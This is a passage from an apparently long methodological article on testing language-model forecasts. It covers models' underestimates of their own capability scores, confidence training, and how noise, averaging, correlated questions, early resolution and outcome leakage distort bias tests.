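Variengien first asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to guess which model they were, allowing several guesses with a probability for each. The models had no system prompt, the background instructions that give a model its name in an ordinary chat app. They correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5).

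The models were also bad at estimating their own ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Haiku is Anthropic's smallest tier and Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The similar estimates may still be efficient. Suppose a model knows only that it is equally likely to be either of two models, which score 174 and 160. Its best guess is 167 in either case, and the errors of +7 and −7 average zero. But not knowing their tier can't explain why recent models as a group guess too low. They could have inferred from the latest events they remember that they are newer than most of the models they have read about.

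Variengien then gave the models access to the web and let them write code to test themselves, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from finding out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date. This inference is sensible, but the models arguably already had the date. If working out the date usually raises the estimate, this violates the martingale property.

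Attempting some problems should have told them more. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts an ECI into an expected score. Such a curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − d)]),

where p is the expected score, θ is the model's ECI, d is the ECI at which a model would score 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. A model could read the curve backwards, from its score to its ECI. After n questions, the standard error of its estimate would be

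1 / (a√[np(1 − p)]).

If a is 0.1, an extra ten points of ECI raises a score from 50% to 73%. A model that gets half of 100 questions right can then estimate its ECI with a standard error of 2 points, which would be enough to reveal a ten-point underestimate. In practice, the model would also need a reliable answer key and more than one benchmark (Epoch AI requires at least four), since models are better at some subjects than others.

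Only the logs could show whether the models disregarded informative test results or never ran such tests.

### A picture that lags behind

Variengien suggests that text about earlier frontier models may shape a model's picture of itself more than its own behaviour does. A model may solve very hard problems over millions of practice attempts during training, but it seems to have no memory of doing so. The text it learns from can only describe models that existed when people wrote it, so if capabilities are rising quickly, that description is out of date by the time the model is released.

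To see what errors this would produce, suppose each new Claude Opus model expects to match the previous one's score. These are the results using Epoch AI's scores:

| Model | Forecast | Actual ECI | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.1 | 143.02 | 144.44 | +1.42 |
| Opus 4.5 | 144.44 | 149.97 | +5.53 |
| Opus 4.6 | 149.97 | 154.98 | +5.01 |
| Opus 4.7 | 154.98 | 155.93 | +0.95 |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.93 | 157.73 | +1.80 |
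| Opus 5 | 157.73 | 161.59 | +3.86 |

All six errors are positive, and they average +3.1 points (t = 3.9, where the threshold for six errors is 2.57). Anyone who had seen the first few could have guessed the sign of the next. The errors are biased but have almost no serial correlation. After subtracting the average, the correlation between each error and the next is only −0.09, so knowing that one error was larger than usual barely helps predict the size of the next.

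Both problems appear together if progress speeds up and stays fast. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Suppose three yearly generations improve by 6 points each and the next three by 14. A forecaster who is always one generation behind makes errors of +6, +6, +6, +14, +14 and +14. These errors average +10, and regressing each error on the previous one gives a slope of 2/3.

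The bias is easy to reduce without hindsight. If each Opus model from 4.5 onwards had added the average improvement up to that point to its forecasts, the forecasts would have been too low by 0.4 points on average instead of 3.4, and the mean squared error would have fallen from 14.9 to 6.3.

However, some of the lag is unpredictable. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, so if Fable 5.2 had given that score as its own in November, its estimate would have been 11.5 points too low. Five months of progress at 14 points a year accounts for about 6 of those points. The rest was unexpected because Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, as Bogaart and colleagues note.

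The outdated picture is a plausible explanation, but Variengien offers it as a belief, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. An outdated picture would matter less if models could sense their own abilities directly. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and test whether the model detects it. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection, although outsiders can't run these tests on the most capable models.

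Learned modesty is another possible explanation. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, studied eight small chat models with and without the chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking. The models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" with the template. In three of them, Maczan found a direction in the internal activity that controlled these disclaimers. Adding this direction made models disclaim as if the template were present. Maczan didn't measure estimates of capability, but a model that has learned to understate its abilities might well give too low an ECI even if it knew the real value.

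### Training models on their own results

If models lack a record of their own performance, training them on one is an obvious remedy. Yax and colleagues did this with ten small open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy as the probability a model gave to the correct option, which let them measure it exactly for each question.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. Yax and colleagues then trained a small addition to each model and a simple formula that turned its internal activity into a prediction. The correlation between this prediction and accuracy was 0.73. Some of the gain may come from using the model's internal activity instead of asking it to state its confidence.

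The training and test questions came from different topics. In arithmetic, the topics were closely related, and the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. In medicine, where the test topics included ophthalmology, its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81).

Yax and colleagues calculate consistency, or how strongly a model favours one option, as

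C = 1 − H / log M, with H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

Here M is the number of options and pⱼ is the probability of option j. C is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always picks the same option.

In models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking. Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model can use it on any question. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer learns from watching someone perform, which is useful only on familiar topics.

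Consistent mistakes don't show up in C because shuffling the same probabilities among the options doesn't change H. Suppose a model answers two questions with four options each, and on both it gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others. If the 97% goes to the right option on the first question and a wrong option on the second, its accuracy is 0.97 on the first and 0.01 on the second, but C is 0.88 on both.

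If the model favours the right option on 80% of such questions, the best prediction it can make from consistency alone is

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78.

The error is +0.19 when the model favours the right option and −0.77 when it favours the wrong one. These errors average to zero, so the prediction is efficient given consistency, even though it misses every confident mistake. It becomes inefficient when the average error depends on the topic. For example, the average error is −0.29 on a topic where the model favours the right option half the time, and +0.14 on one where it does so 95% of the time. The same signal can therefore lead a model to overrate itself on one topic and underrate itself on another.

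Yax and colleagues found that on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was high where its accuracy was near 1 and also on many questions where its accuracy was near 0. The rise in confidence near zero accuracy is good evidence that the model was relying on consistency, because an ordinary noisy forecaster's confidence would keep falling as accuracy fell. This pattern alone doesn't show that the predictions were inefficient, since the analysis sorts them by outcome.

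Sampling several answers has the same problem. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three extra answers to each. All three extra answers supported the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 compared with 0.77 and 0.79. Stated confidence therefore seems to have reflected some useful information beyond how often the models repeated an answer, although three extra answers measure repetition only roughly.

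A record of past results can also go out of date. Yax and colleagues trained each added predictor to estimate the original model's accuracy. If a developer later improved the model but kept the old predictor, they would recreate the lag that Variengien describes.

### How a model can do both

A model can underrate its ability and still overrate its chance of success on a task, because its forecast also depends on how hard it thinks the task is. Suppose a model has an ECI of 174 and the tasks have a d of 174, so it would succeed half the time. With a = 0.1 again, if the model believes that its ECI is 164 and that the tasks have a d of 154, it will predict a 73% success rate. It then underrates its ECI by 10 points (an error of +10) but overrates its success rate by 23 percentage points (an error of −23).

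There is some evidence that models misjudge difficulty in this way. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's accuracy fell much more than its confidence when the questions went from high-school biology to expert chemistry. Barkan and colleagues also found that every model they tested on coding tasks overestimated itself, although they didn't ask the models to rate their general ability.

The generation of the model probably matters less. Overconfidence fell with each step up in capability among the Claude models that Barkan and colleagues tested, but newer models don't seem to underrate themselves consistently. When models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 directed a simulated household agent, the models' forecasts were still too high. Those tasks included random setbacks, so the models may have misjudged the simulator more than themselves.

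How the question is asked clearly has some effect. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the ratings changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Changes that small can't turn a large overestimate into an underestimate, but bigger changes to the question can. Llama 3 70B became underconfident in college biology when Xu and colleagues had it estimate its score without answering the questions. Asking for an ECI estimate is a bigger change still, because the model has to be familiar with the scale. A model that has never been shown a score above 162 might guess too low even if it can predict exactly which problems it can solve.

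The difference between tasks and general ability looks like the best explanation so far, but nobody seems to have published both kinds of forecast for the same models on the same tasks.

### Putting both forecasts on one scale

A tester could compare the two kinds of forecast by asking old and new models to estimate their ECI, their overall score on a 200-task benchmark, and their chance of solving each task. Epoch AI's curve for that benchmark would convert the ECI estimate into an expected score, so all three forecasts would be in percentage points. The models would then attempt the tasks. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the actual score would be about 3.5 points, small enough to detect an average error of ten points.

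The possible explanations predict different results:

- If the kind of question matters, the same model will be too low when its forecast comes from the ECI estimate and too high when it comes from individual tasks.
- If the generation matters, all three forecasts will go from too high in older models to too low in newer ones.
- If the way of asking matters, the sign will change between different wordings of the same question, or when the tester adds a system prompt.

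Two tests could help explain why a model underestimates its own ECI. The tester could give the model its name and a list of recent scores, including its predecessor's. This should remove most of the error if the cause is outdated knowledge of other models, but not if it is modesty. The tester could also ask the model to estimate the ECI of another company's model released on the same day. If that estimate is too low by a similar amount, the model is underrating the whole frontier rather than itself in particular.

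## When noise, averaging or dependent data mislead the tests

A language model may answer the same question with 62% one minute and 55% the next, with no news in between. This random variation can make a model that responds correctly to news look as if it overreacts. Averaging many forecasts tends to make them look as if they underreact, and groups of related questions can make either pattern look much more certain than it is.

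### Why random answers look like overreaction

Let R₁ and R₂ be the efficient forecasts of an event before and after some news, so the true revision is r = R₂ − R₁. Suppose the model adds independent noise each time it answers, so that F₁ = R₁ + u₁ and F₂ = R₂ + u₂. Then

Y − F₂ = (Y − R₂) − u₂,

F₂ − F₁ = r + u₂ − u₁.

The noise in the second answer, u₂, appears in both lines with opposite signs. If that answer happens to be five points too high, the revision is five points too large and the error five points too low. Nothing else in the two lines is correlated, so their covariance is −σ²ᵤ, where σ²ᵤ is the variance of the noise. If σ²ᵣ is the variance of the true revisions, the error-on-revision slope is

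b = −σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵣ + 2σ²ᵤ).

With σ²ᵤ = 1 and σ²ᵣ = 4, the slope is −1/6, or about −0.17. If there is no news, the slope is −0.5, no matter how small the noise is.

The test correctly shows that these forecasts are inefficient. After a large upward revision, a user could improve the forecast by reversing part of the revision. But the model responds appropriately to news, so training it to respond less would be the wrong fix.

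Noise can also hide underreaction. If the slope would be b₀ without noise, then with noise it is

b = (b₀σ²ᵣ − σ²ᵤ) / (σ²ᵣ + 2σ²ᵤ).

The model in the opening case moves ten points when it should move twenty, so b₀ is 1. If its answers also vary randomly with a standard deviation of ten points, the slope is exactly zero and the model looks efficient.

Noise also gives successive revisions a negative correlation and pushes the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope below 1. In Augenblick and Rabin's movement test, it adds 2σ²ᵤ of excess movement at every step. For a forecast that starts near 50% and changes ten times, counting the final step to the outcome, noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points produces about 20% too much movement, which is as much as Augenblick and Rabin found in people.

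De Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, found that both noise and bias in analysts' earnings forecasts rise strongly with the forecast horizon, and that the rise in noise alone can turn a positive slope negative at long horizons. So a model that seems to underreact at short horizons and overreact at long ones may just be giving less stable answers about the distant future.

Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, tried to measure the effect of noise on professional forecasts of US inflation. They attributed movements shared across forecasters to news or a common mood and treated the rest as noise, which made up 10% to 30% of the mean squared error. The slopes for individual forecasters ranged from −0.36 to −0.32. Efficient forecasters would produce such slopes if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.82 to 0.94 percentage points, depending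 on the horizon. The estimated standard deviation was 0.72 to 0.99 points.

Juodis and Kučinskas conclude that the overreaction is probably real, because errors in recording people's opinions are unlikely to account for most of the noise. But random changes in the opinions themselves would bias the slope in the same way. Their conclusion is better supported by the possibility that some of the estimated noise is sensible responses to private information, which would not bias the slope.

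Noise can also persist from one forecast to the next. If the noise in successive forecasts has a correlation of φ, the slope for an otherwise efficient forecaster is −σ²ᵤ(1 − φ) divided by the variance of the reported revisions. A bias that stays constant throughout a question has φ = 1, so the slope is zero.

### Could noise explain Qwen3-32B's results?

Qwen3-32B had negative slopes at every level of persistence when it forecast artificial series. Ordinary sampling randomness does not explain this, because Gao and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable next piece of text every time. Small numerical differences between runs can still change an occasional answer, but the results held when they varied the number of prompts processed together.

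A model can be noisy even when its output isn't random. It might respond to an irrelevant detail, such as an unusual number thirty steps back, in the same way every time. This has the same effect on the regression as random noise.

The spread of the forecasts shows how large such noise would have to be. At a persistence of 0, rational forecasts don't vary, but Qwen3-32B's one-step and two-step forecasts had standard deviations of 18.9 and 21.2. If all of that were independent noise, the slope would be

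−18.9² / (18.9² + 21.2²) = −0.44.

The same calculation for the other series subtracts the variance of the rational forecasts first. The last column gives the slope for a model that always repeats the latest value:

| Persistence | Actual slope | Slope from noise alone | Slope from repeating the latest value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.46 | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.30 |
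| 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

Noise alone fits the slopes very well but fits other results less well. With noise this large, revisions should explain about 17% of the variation in errors at a persistence of 0.8, but they explained only 12%. The noise would also have to raise the spread of the forecasts to roughly the spread of the series at every level of persistence, which would be quite a coincidence.

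A mixture seems more likely. Suppose the model, at a persistence of 0.8, repeated the latest value with random scatter of about 14 points one step ahead and 11 points two steps ahead. This would reproduce both the slope and the 12%. The forecasts would have standard deviations of about 36 and 35, close to the actual 34.5 and 35.2.

Scatter alone could account for the entire slope on random walks, so the apparent overreaction there is weak evidence against the idea that models overreact only when the effects of news are temporary.

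Regressing the forecasts on the latest value would largely distinguish noise from extrapolation. At a persistence of 0, noise alone gives a weight of zero, while repeating the latest value gives a weight of one. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of regression for stock returns and found that past returns explained 63% of the variation in the model's forecasts, after adjusting for company and month averages. Noise can't produce that, so the model does extrapolate from past stock returns.

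### Asking more than once

A tester can ask a language model the same question ten times in separate conversations and average the answers, whereas researchers who study people usually get one answer from each person at each date. Averaging m independent answers divides the noise variance by m. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, averaging ten answers at each date would shrink the false slope from −0.17 to −0.02.

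Two answers at each date are enough to remove the bias entirely, at least in large samples. Call the two runs A and B. The tester uses B's revision as an instrument for A's, which means estimating the slope from the part of the revision that the two runs share:

b = Cov(Y − F₂ᴬ, F₂ᴮ − F₁ᴮ) / Cov(F₂ᴬ − F₁ᴬ, F₂ᴮ − F₁ᴮ).

The noise in run A is independent of the noise in run B, so it drops out of both covariances and leaves b₀. The tester can then swap the runs and average the two estimates. This works best with news that changes the forecasts substantially, because otherwise the denominator will be close to zero and the estimate will be erratic.

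Neither run must have access to the other's answers. Both should be given the same articles, because otherwise their answers will differ due to information as well as noise. At a temperature of zero, repeating an identical prompt will not reveal the noise, so the tester has to vary something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of the articles.

A developer may still care about the slope for single answers, since most users get only one answer. Reporting it alongside the slope for averaged answers would show how much of the problem averaging can fix.

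### Why averages look slow

The post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined whether revisions to Metaculus's community forecast, which combines many people's forecasts, predict later revisions. It found signs that revisions tended to reverse on questions with few forecasters, where a few people can move the forecast, as they would if much of the movement were noise. On questions with many forecasters, revisions tended slightly to continue in the same direction. A single estimate for all questions could have come out near zero and hidden both patterns.

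The momentum doesn't necessarily mean that the individual forecasters were slow. Suppose everyone starts with a forecast of 0 for a quantity Y with variance 1. Each forecaster then receives a different signal, sᵢ = Y + εᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent and also have variance 1. The efficient forecast is sᵢ/2, because half of the signal's variance is noise. With this forecast, each forecaster's error-on-revision slope is zero.

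With many forecasters, the εᵢ cancel and the average forecast is Y/2. The revision is then Y/2 and the error is also Y/2, so the slope is 1, the same as for the underreacting model. For the average of n forecasters, the slope is

b = (n − 1) / (n + 1),

which is 0.33 for two forecasters and 0.82 for ten. Each of them sensibly discounts their own signal, but the average signal is more reliable and deserves less of a discount.

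This is why, as Larsen-Hallock and colleagues explain, rationality alone implies a slope of zero for an individual, but a slope of zero for an average also requires that everyone has full information. For example, the inflation forecasts that Juodis and Kučinskas studied gave slopes of about −0.34 for individuals but +0.35 to +1.15 when averaged. Sung's *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise* (2022) proposes that it takes people effort to process their own memories as well as outside news, which would be consistent with both signs.

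Whether an ensemble of AI forecasts has this problem depends on whether its members have the same information. If ten copies of a model read the same articles, averaging mostly removes noise, and an efficient model's slope should approach zero. If each copy runs its own search and finds different articles, the average can appear to underreact even when no copy does. Different models reading the same articles fall in between, because they may have learned different information in training.

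A tester can check this by giving one copy all the articles the others found. If the slope is positive for the average but near zero for this copy, the error probably comes from how the system combines forecasts. Moving the average further from its starting point would help, but training the individual copies to react more strongly would not.

Averaging forecasts doesn't remove errors that the forecasters share. In an earlier version of their paper, de Silva and Thesmar (2021) found that averages across more analysts were less noisy, but some noise remained even with very large numbers of analysts. Copies of the same model probably share more of their errors than analysts do.

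### Many questions, few independent outcomes

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about US policy in 2025, two months before the 2024 presidential election. Each event has an 80% chance of happening if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does, and the election is a coin toss. The efficient forecast is 50% for every question. If the first party wins, about 80 of the events happen and the average error is +0.30. A simple t-test gives

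t = 0.30 / (0.40/√100) = 7.5,

which looks like overwhelming evidence of bias. But the model made no mistake, and the tester has really observed only one surprise.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecaster who assumed one party would win would have a good chance of topping a leaderboard. In this example, adapted from that paper, a model that gave 80% to every question would have a mean squared error of 0.16 if it guessed the election correctly and 0.52 if not, for an average of 0.34. The efficient forecaster always scores 0.25. If many models gamble this way, the top-ranked model will probably be one that got lucky.

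If every pair of n errors has a correlation of c, their average is as informative as

n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 questions are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and even a million would be worth only five.

The standard remedy is clustered standard errors. The tester groups questions that share a cause, adds up the errors in each group, and measures how much these totals vary:

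SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over groups of (sum of (eᵢ − ē) within the group)²].

If questions whose errors share a cause are grouped together, those errors count as one large surprise instead of many small ones. This method needs at least a few dozen groups, so it can't fix a test in which every question depends on one election. Questions with overlapping forecast periods are also exposed to the same surprises, and grouping them by calendar period is one way to account for this.

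Asking more models only partly substitutes for asking more questions, because different models' errors can be correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without a search tool. All three gave probabilities that were too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74.

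Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise" and estimates that all three together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent models. The formula above gives slightly less, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2, so we can estimate the average error from the 1,704 forecasts about as precisely as from 670 independent ones.

However, a high correlation doesn't show that the models share mistakes. Errors on the same event all depend on its outcome, so two models that both knew every event's true probability would have identical errors and a correlation of 1. In the averaging example, forecasters with separate signals had errors that correlated at 0.5. The similar upward bias in all three models is better evidence of a shared mistake. Spiro could have tested this more directly by measuring how far each model departed from a good benchmark, such as the Metaculus community forecast, and whether the models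 departed in the same direction. The models date from 2024, and newer ones with search tools may have more or less in common.

The same caution applies to surveys of people. *Forecasting* (2020) describes how economists who pooled many people's forecasts in one regression had to consider the shocks those people shared.

### How many questions a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of size δ at the 5% level, a tester needs about

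n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

independent questions, where s is the standard deviation of the errors. For yes-or-no events, 0.45 is a typical value of s. Detecting a five-point bias then takes

7.84 × 0.45² / 0.05² = 635

questions. A ten-point bias takes about 160, and a two-point bias about 4,000.

Dependence between questions can sharply increase the number a tester needs. If the questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the tester needs 2.8 times as many, or about 1,780 instead of 635. Using ten models whose errors correlate as strongly as those in Spiro's study would reduce the 635 only to about 500, and would test the models' average bias rather than the bias of any one model.

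### Forecasts that err on the safe side

All the tests assume that the forecaster was trying to report an expectation. A model that warns people about floods might reasonably treat a missed flood as worse than a false alarm. Suppose it multiplies the squared error by a if the event happens and by 1 if it does not. When the true probability is p, the best forecast for this penalty is

f = ap / (ap + 1 − p).

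With a = 3 and p = 20%, the model's objective requires it to report 43%, even though its own estimate of the probability is correct. Its errors will average −0.23, and every test for bias will eventually reject the hypothesis that its forecasts are unbiased.

For quantities, the size of the bias can also depend on how uncertain the forecaster is. If an underestimate is three times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, the best forecast is the 75th percentile of the possible outcomes. For a normal distribution, that is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. This gap grows with uncertainty, so anything that predicts uncertainty will also predict the errors.

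Chat training could plausibly teach a model such a preference, since people may be angrier about a missed danger than a needless warning. A tester can check for this by stating in the prompt how errors are penalized, then varying the penalty. If the forecasts change with the penalty, the original bias may have come from the objective the model assumed. If they don't, mistaken beliefs are a more likely cause, although the model may be ignoring the instruction.

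Barkan and colleagues warned the models they tested about wrongly predicting success. The warning should have pushed the models towards predicting failure, but they were still overconfident, which makes the finding of overconfidence stronger.

### Questions that resolved early

A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve to Yes at any time, but it can't resolve to No until 2036. If a tester in 2024 collects only questions that have already resolved, the sample will include questions like this one only if they resolved to Yes.

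Suppose each of 1,000 events has a 5% chance of happening each year until it happens. Each has a 40% chance of happening within ten years, so an efficient forecaster says 40%. After one year, about 50 events have happened, and only those questions have resolved. The forecaster's error on each of them is +0.60, which looks like a severe tendency to underestimate change. Questions that can resolve early only to No, such as "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", have the opposite problem.

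The Sudan question comes from a real dataset in which Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of questions had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% had. If the 3.8% all resolved to Yes after forecasts of 40%, those questions alone would add about 2.3 points to the average error. Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer. This rule excludes the Sudan question until 2036, even if a war has already started.

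### Patterns that disappear on new questions

A tester with five models, two prompts and two types of question can run 20 tests of the same hypothesis. If all the forecasts are efficient and the tests are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives p < 0.0025. Detecting a five-point bias then takes about 1,210 questions per test instead of 635.

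Alternatively, the tester can report how many tests were significant and compare that with the number expected by chance. Juodis and Kučinskas did this when they checked whether their estimates of noise predicted inflation, which real noise should not. They ran 705 regressions, one for each of 141 forecasters at five horizons. About 3.5% were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Reporting only the 25 or so significant results would have made some forecasters' noise estimates seem to contain information.

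Even a real bias may be too small to correct. A tester who estimates the bias from n questions and subtracts it from later forecasts changes the expected squared error by

s²/n − δ²,

where δ is the true bias. With 500 independent questions and s = 0.45, the correction helps only if the bias is larger than two points. On the original questions, subtracting the average error always appears to help, so only new questions can show whether the correction works.

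Frank, Gao and Yang (2023), in *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, argue that good forecasters may fail efficiency tests for a related reason. A forecaster with limited data doesn't know exactly how much weight each piece of news deserves, and often does better by shrinking its estimated weights towards zero. The forecasts then predictably respond too little to news, but shrinking reduces the error from badly estimated weights. Frank and colleagues used machine-learning methods that shrink weights in this way to forecast company earnings from 1986 to 2019. The forecasts had a mean squared error 7% lower than human analysts', yet they failed the error-on-revision test as badly, with slopes near zero one year ahead and strongly negative two years ahead.

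In Frank and colleagues' theoretical model, failure can also occur without shrinkage, because the forecaster uses only the latest noisy signal and forgets the one before. If the quantity being forecast has a persistence of 0.8 and half of the variation in each signal is noise, the slope is −0.32 even with no shrinkage. A forecaster who combined the old and new signals correctly would have a slope of zero and smaller errors. The negative slope therefore reflects a real, correctable mistake, although it isn't an overreaction in the psychological sense.

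Frank and colleagues recommend judging forecasts by their accuracy on new data. For language models, the new questions should also come from a different period, because questions from the same months may be affected by the same unexpected events. Paleka and colleagues add that the forecast date has to change as well as the resolution dates. If a tester asks about 2025 and 2026 but makes all the forecasts in September 2024, the same election will affect both sets of answers.

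## When the model already knows the outcome

Most tests of language model forecasts use past events, because waiting for new ones is slow. In a backtest, the tester gives the model a past date, asks for a forecast as of that date, and compares it with what happened. The test assumes that no information from after that date affected the forecast. If the model picked up the outcome from its training data or a search, the outcome has leaked. Leakage makes forecasts look too accurate. It can also make an efficient forecaster appear to underreact, or hide a real overreaction.

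### How the outcome gets in

Training data can leak an outcome without containing the question or directly stating the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes how later events determine the outcome and also shape what people write. For example, a model asked whether a country will enter a recession may have learned from later articles about layoffs there.

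Revised statistics are a less obvious way for later information to reach the model. Agencies often revise their first estimates of growth, so a prompt with today's figure for an old quarter gives the model information nobody had at the time. Companies revise their figures too. Paleka and colleagues note that Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer report the original values.

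Search tools leak outcomes because their date filters are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result had a January date but highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October. Correctly dated pages can leak information too, because today's search engine selects which ones to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

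Questions written after the event can give away the answer by themselves. Researchers often generate them from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless a body had been found there. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

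### What partial leakage does to the tests

Suppose leakage moves the forecast a share κ of the way from the honest forecast H to the outcome:

F = H + κ(Y − H).

The error is then (1 − κ)(Y − H), so the squared error is multiplied by (1 − κ)². Moving halfway to the outcome (κ = 0.5) removes 75% of the squared error.

If the honest forecast is efficient, its error is uncorrelated with H, and the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope is

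β = [Var(H) + κVar(Y − H)] / [Var(H) + κ²Var(Y − H)].

The slope is above 1 whenever κ is between 0 and 1. If the two variances are equal and κ is 0.5, the slope is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. The forecasts then do not look extreme enough, which a tester would normally read as underreaction.

The error-on-revision regression is more robust. Let R₁ and R₂ be the efficient forecasts before and after some news. If κ is the same for both forecasts, then

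F₂ − F₁ = (1 − κ)(R₂ − R₁),

Y − F₂ = (1 − κ)(Y − R₂).

The revision and the error shrink by the same factor, so the slope stays at zero. But if leakage grows from κ₁ to κ₂, the revision also contains (κ₂ − κ₁)(Y − R₂), which is part of the remaining surprise. The slope becomes

b = (1 − κ₂)(κ₂ − κ₁)Var(Y − R₂) / [(1 − κ₁)²Var(R₂ − R₁) + (κ₂ − κ₁)²Var(Y − R₂)],

which is positive as long as κ₂ is below 1. This could happen if the second forecast uses a search that returns a wrongly dated page. If leakage shrinks between the forecasts, the slope is negative.

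The effects are larger in the running example, where the correct forecaster moves from 50% to 70% or 30% and the overreacting model moves to 80% or 20%:

| Share leaked (κ) | Squared error, correct forecaster | Mincer–Zarnowitz slope, correct forecaster | Mincer–Zarnowitz slope, overreacting model | Error-on-revision slope, correct forecaster, if only the second forecast leaks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
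| 0 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.45 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.57 | 1.35 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.09 |

When κ is about 0.14, the overreacting model has a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope of exactly 1 and passes the test. It appears to underreact when κ is 0.5.

In a backtest with leaked outcomes, moving probabilities away from 50% will improve the score even if the model's forecasts are already well calibrated without leakage. The same correction would then make live forecasts worse.

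Constant leakage also produces a positive Martingale Score. If κ is 0.5 in the example, the correct forecaster starts at 75% for events that will happen and 25% for those that won't. After the news, the forecasts average 79% and 21%. On average, they move further in the direction they already leaned, although no belief was entrenched.

Tests are safer when they use a variable that leakage doesn't affect, such as last month's return. A constant κ shrinks the relationship between that variable and the error but can't reverse it. Leakage therefore probably doesn't explain Qwen3-32B's extrapolation of stock returns, and may have made it look weaker than it is.

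Zhang and Stadie measured κ by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on the same text, except that the articles about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for only one copy. One article per question moved forecasts an estimated 24% of the way to the outcome, and 64 articles moved them 42%. In the running example, a κ of 0.24 would raise the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope to 1.74, close to the maximum of 1.75.

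A slope above 1 is still a poor detector of leakage. Zhang and Stadie tried a closely related statistic, the covariance between the forecast and its error, which should be positive when an outcome has partly leaked. It was negative throughout their experiment because the models' overconfidence outweighed the effect of the leakage. The statistic detected leakage only after they corrected for overconfidence and compared the two copies.

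### Changing the date in the prompt

Many researchers tell the model to ignore everything it knows from after the forecast date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether models can do this. In one prompt, the date is 15 May 2005, the Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. The model must forecast the interest rate a year later without using any other knowledge from after 15 May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and the same 2002 cutoff, but gives the date as 15 February 2030.

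If the model obeys the cutoff and the date has no other effect on its forecasts, both prompts should produce the same distribution. A difference in this first test suggests that the model used information from after the cutoff.

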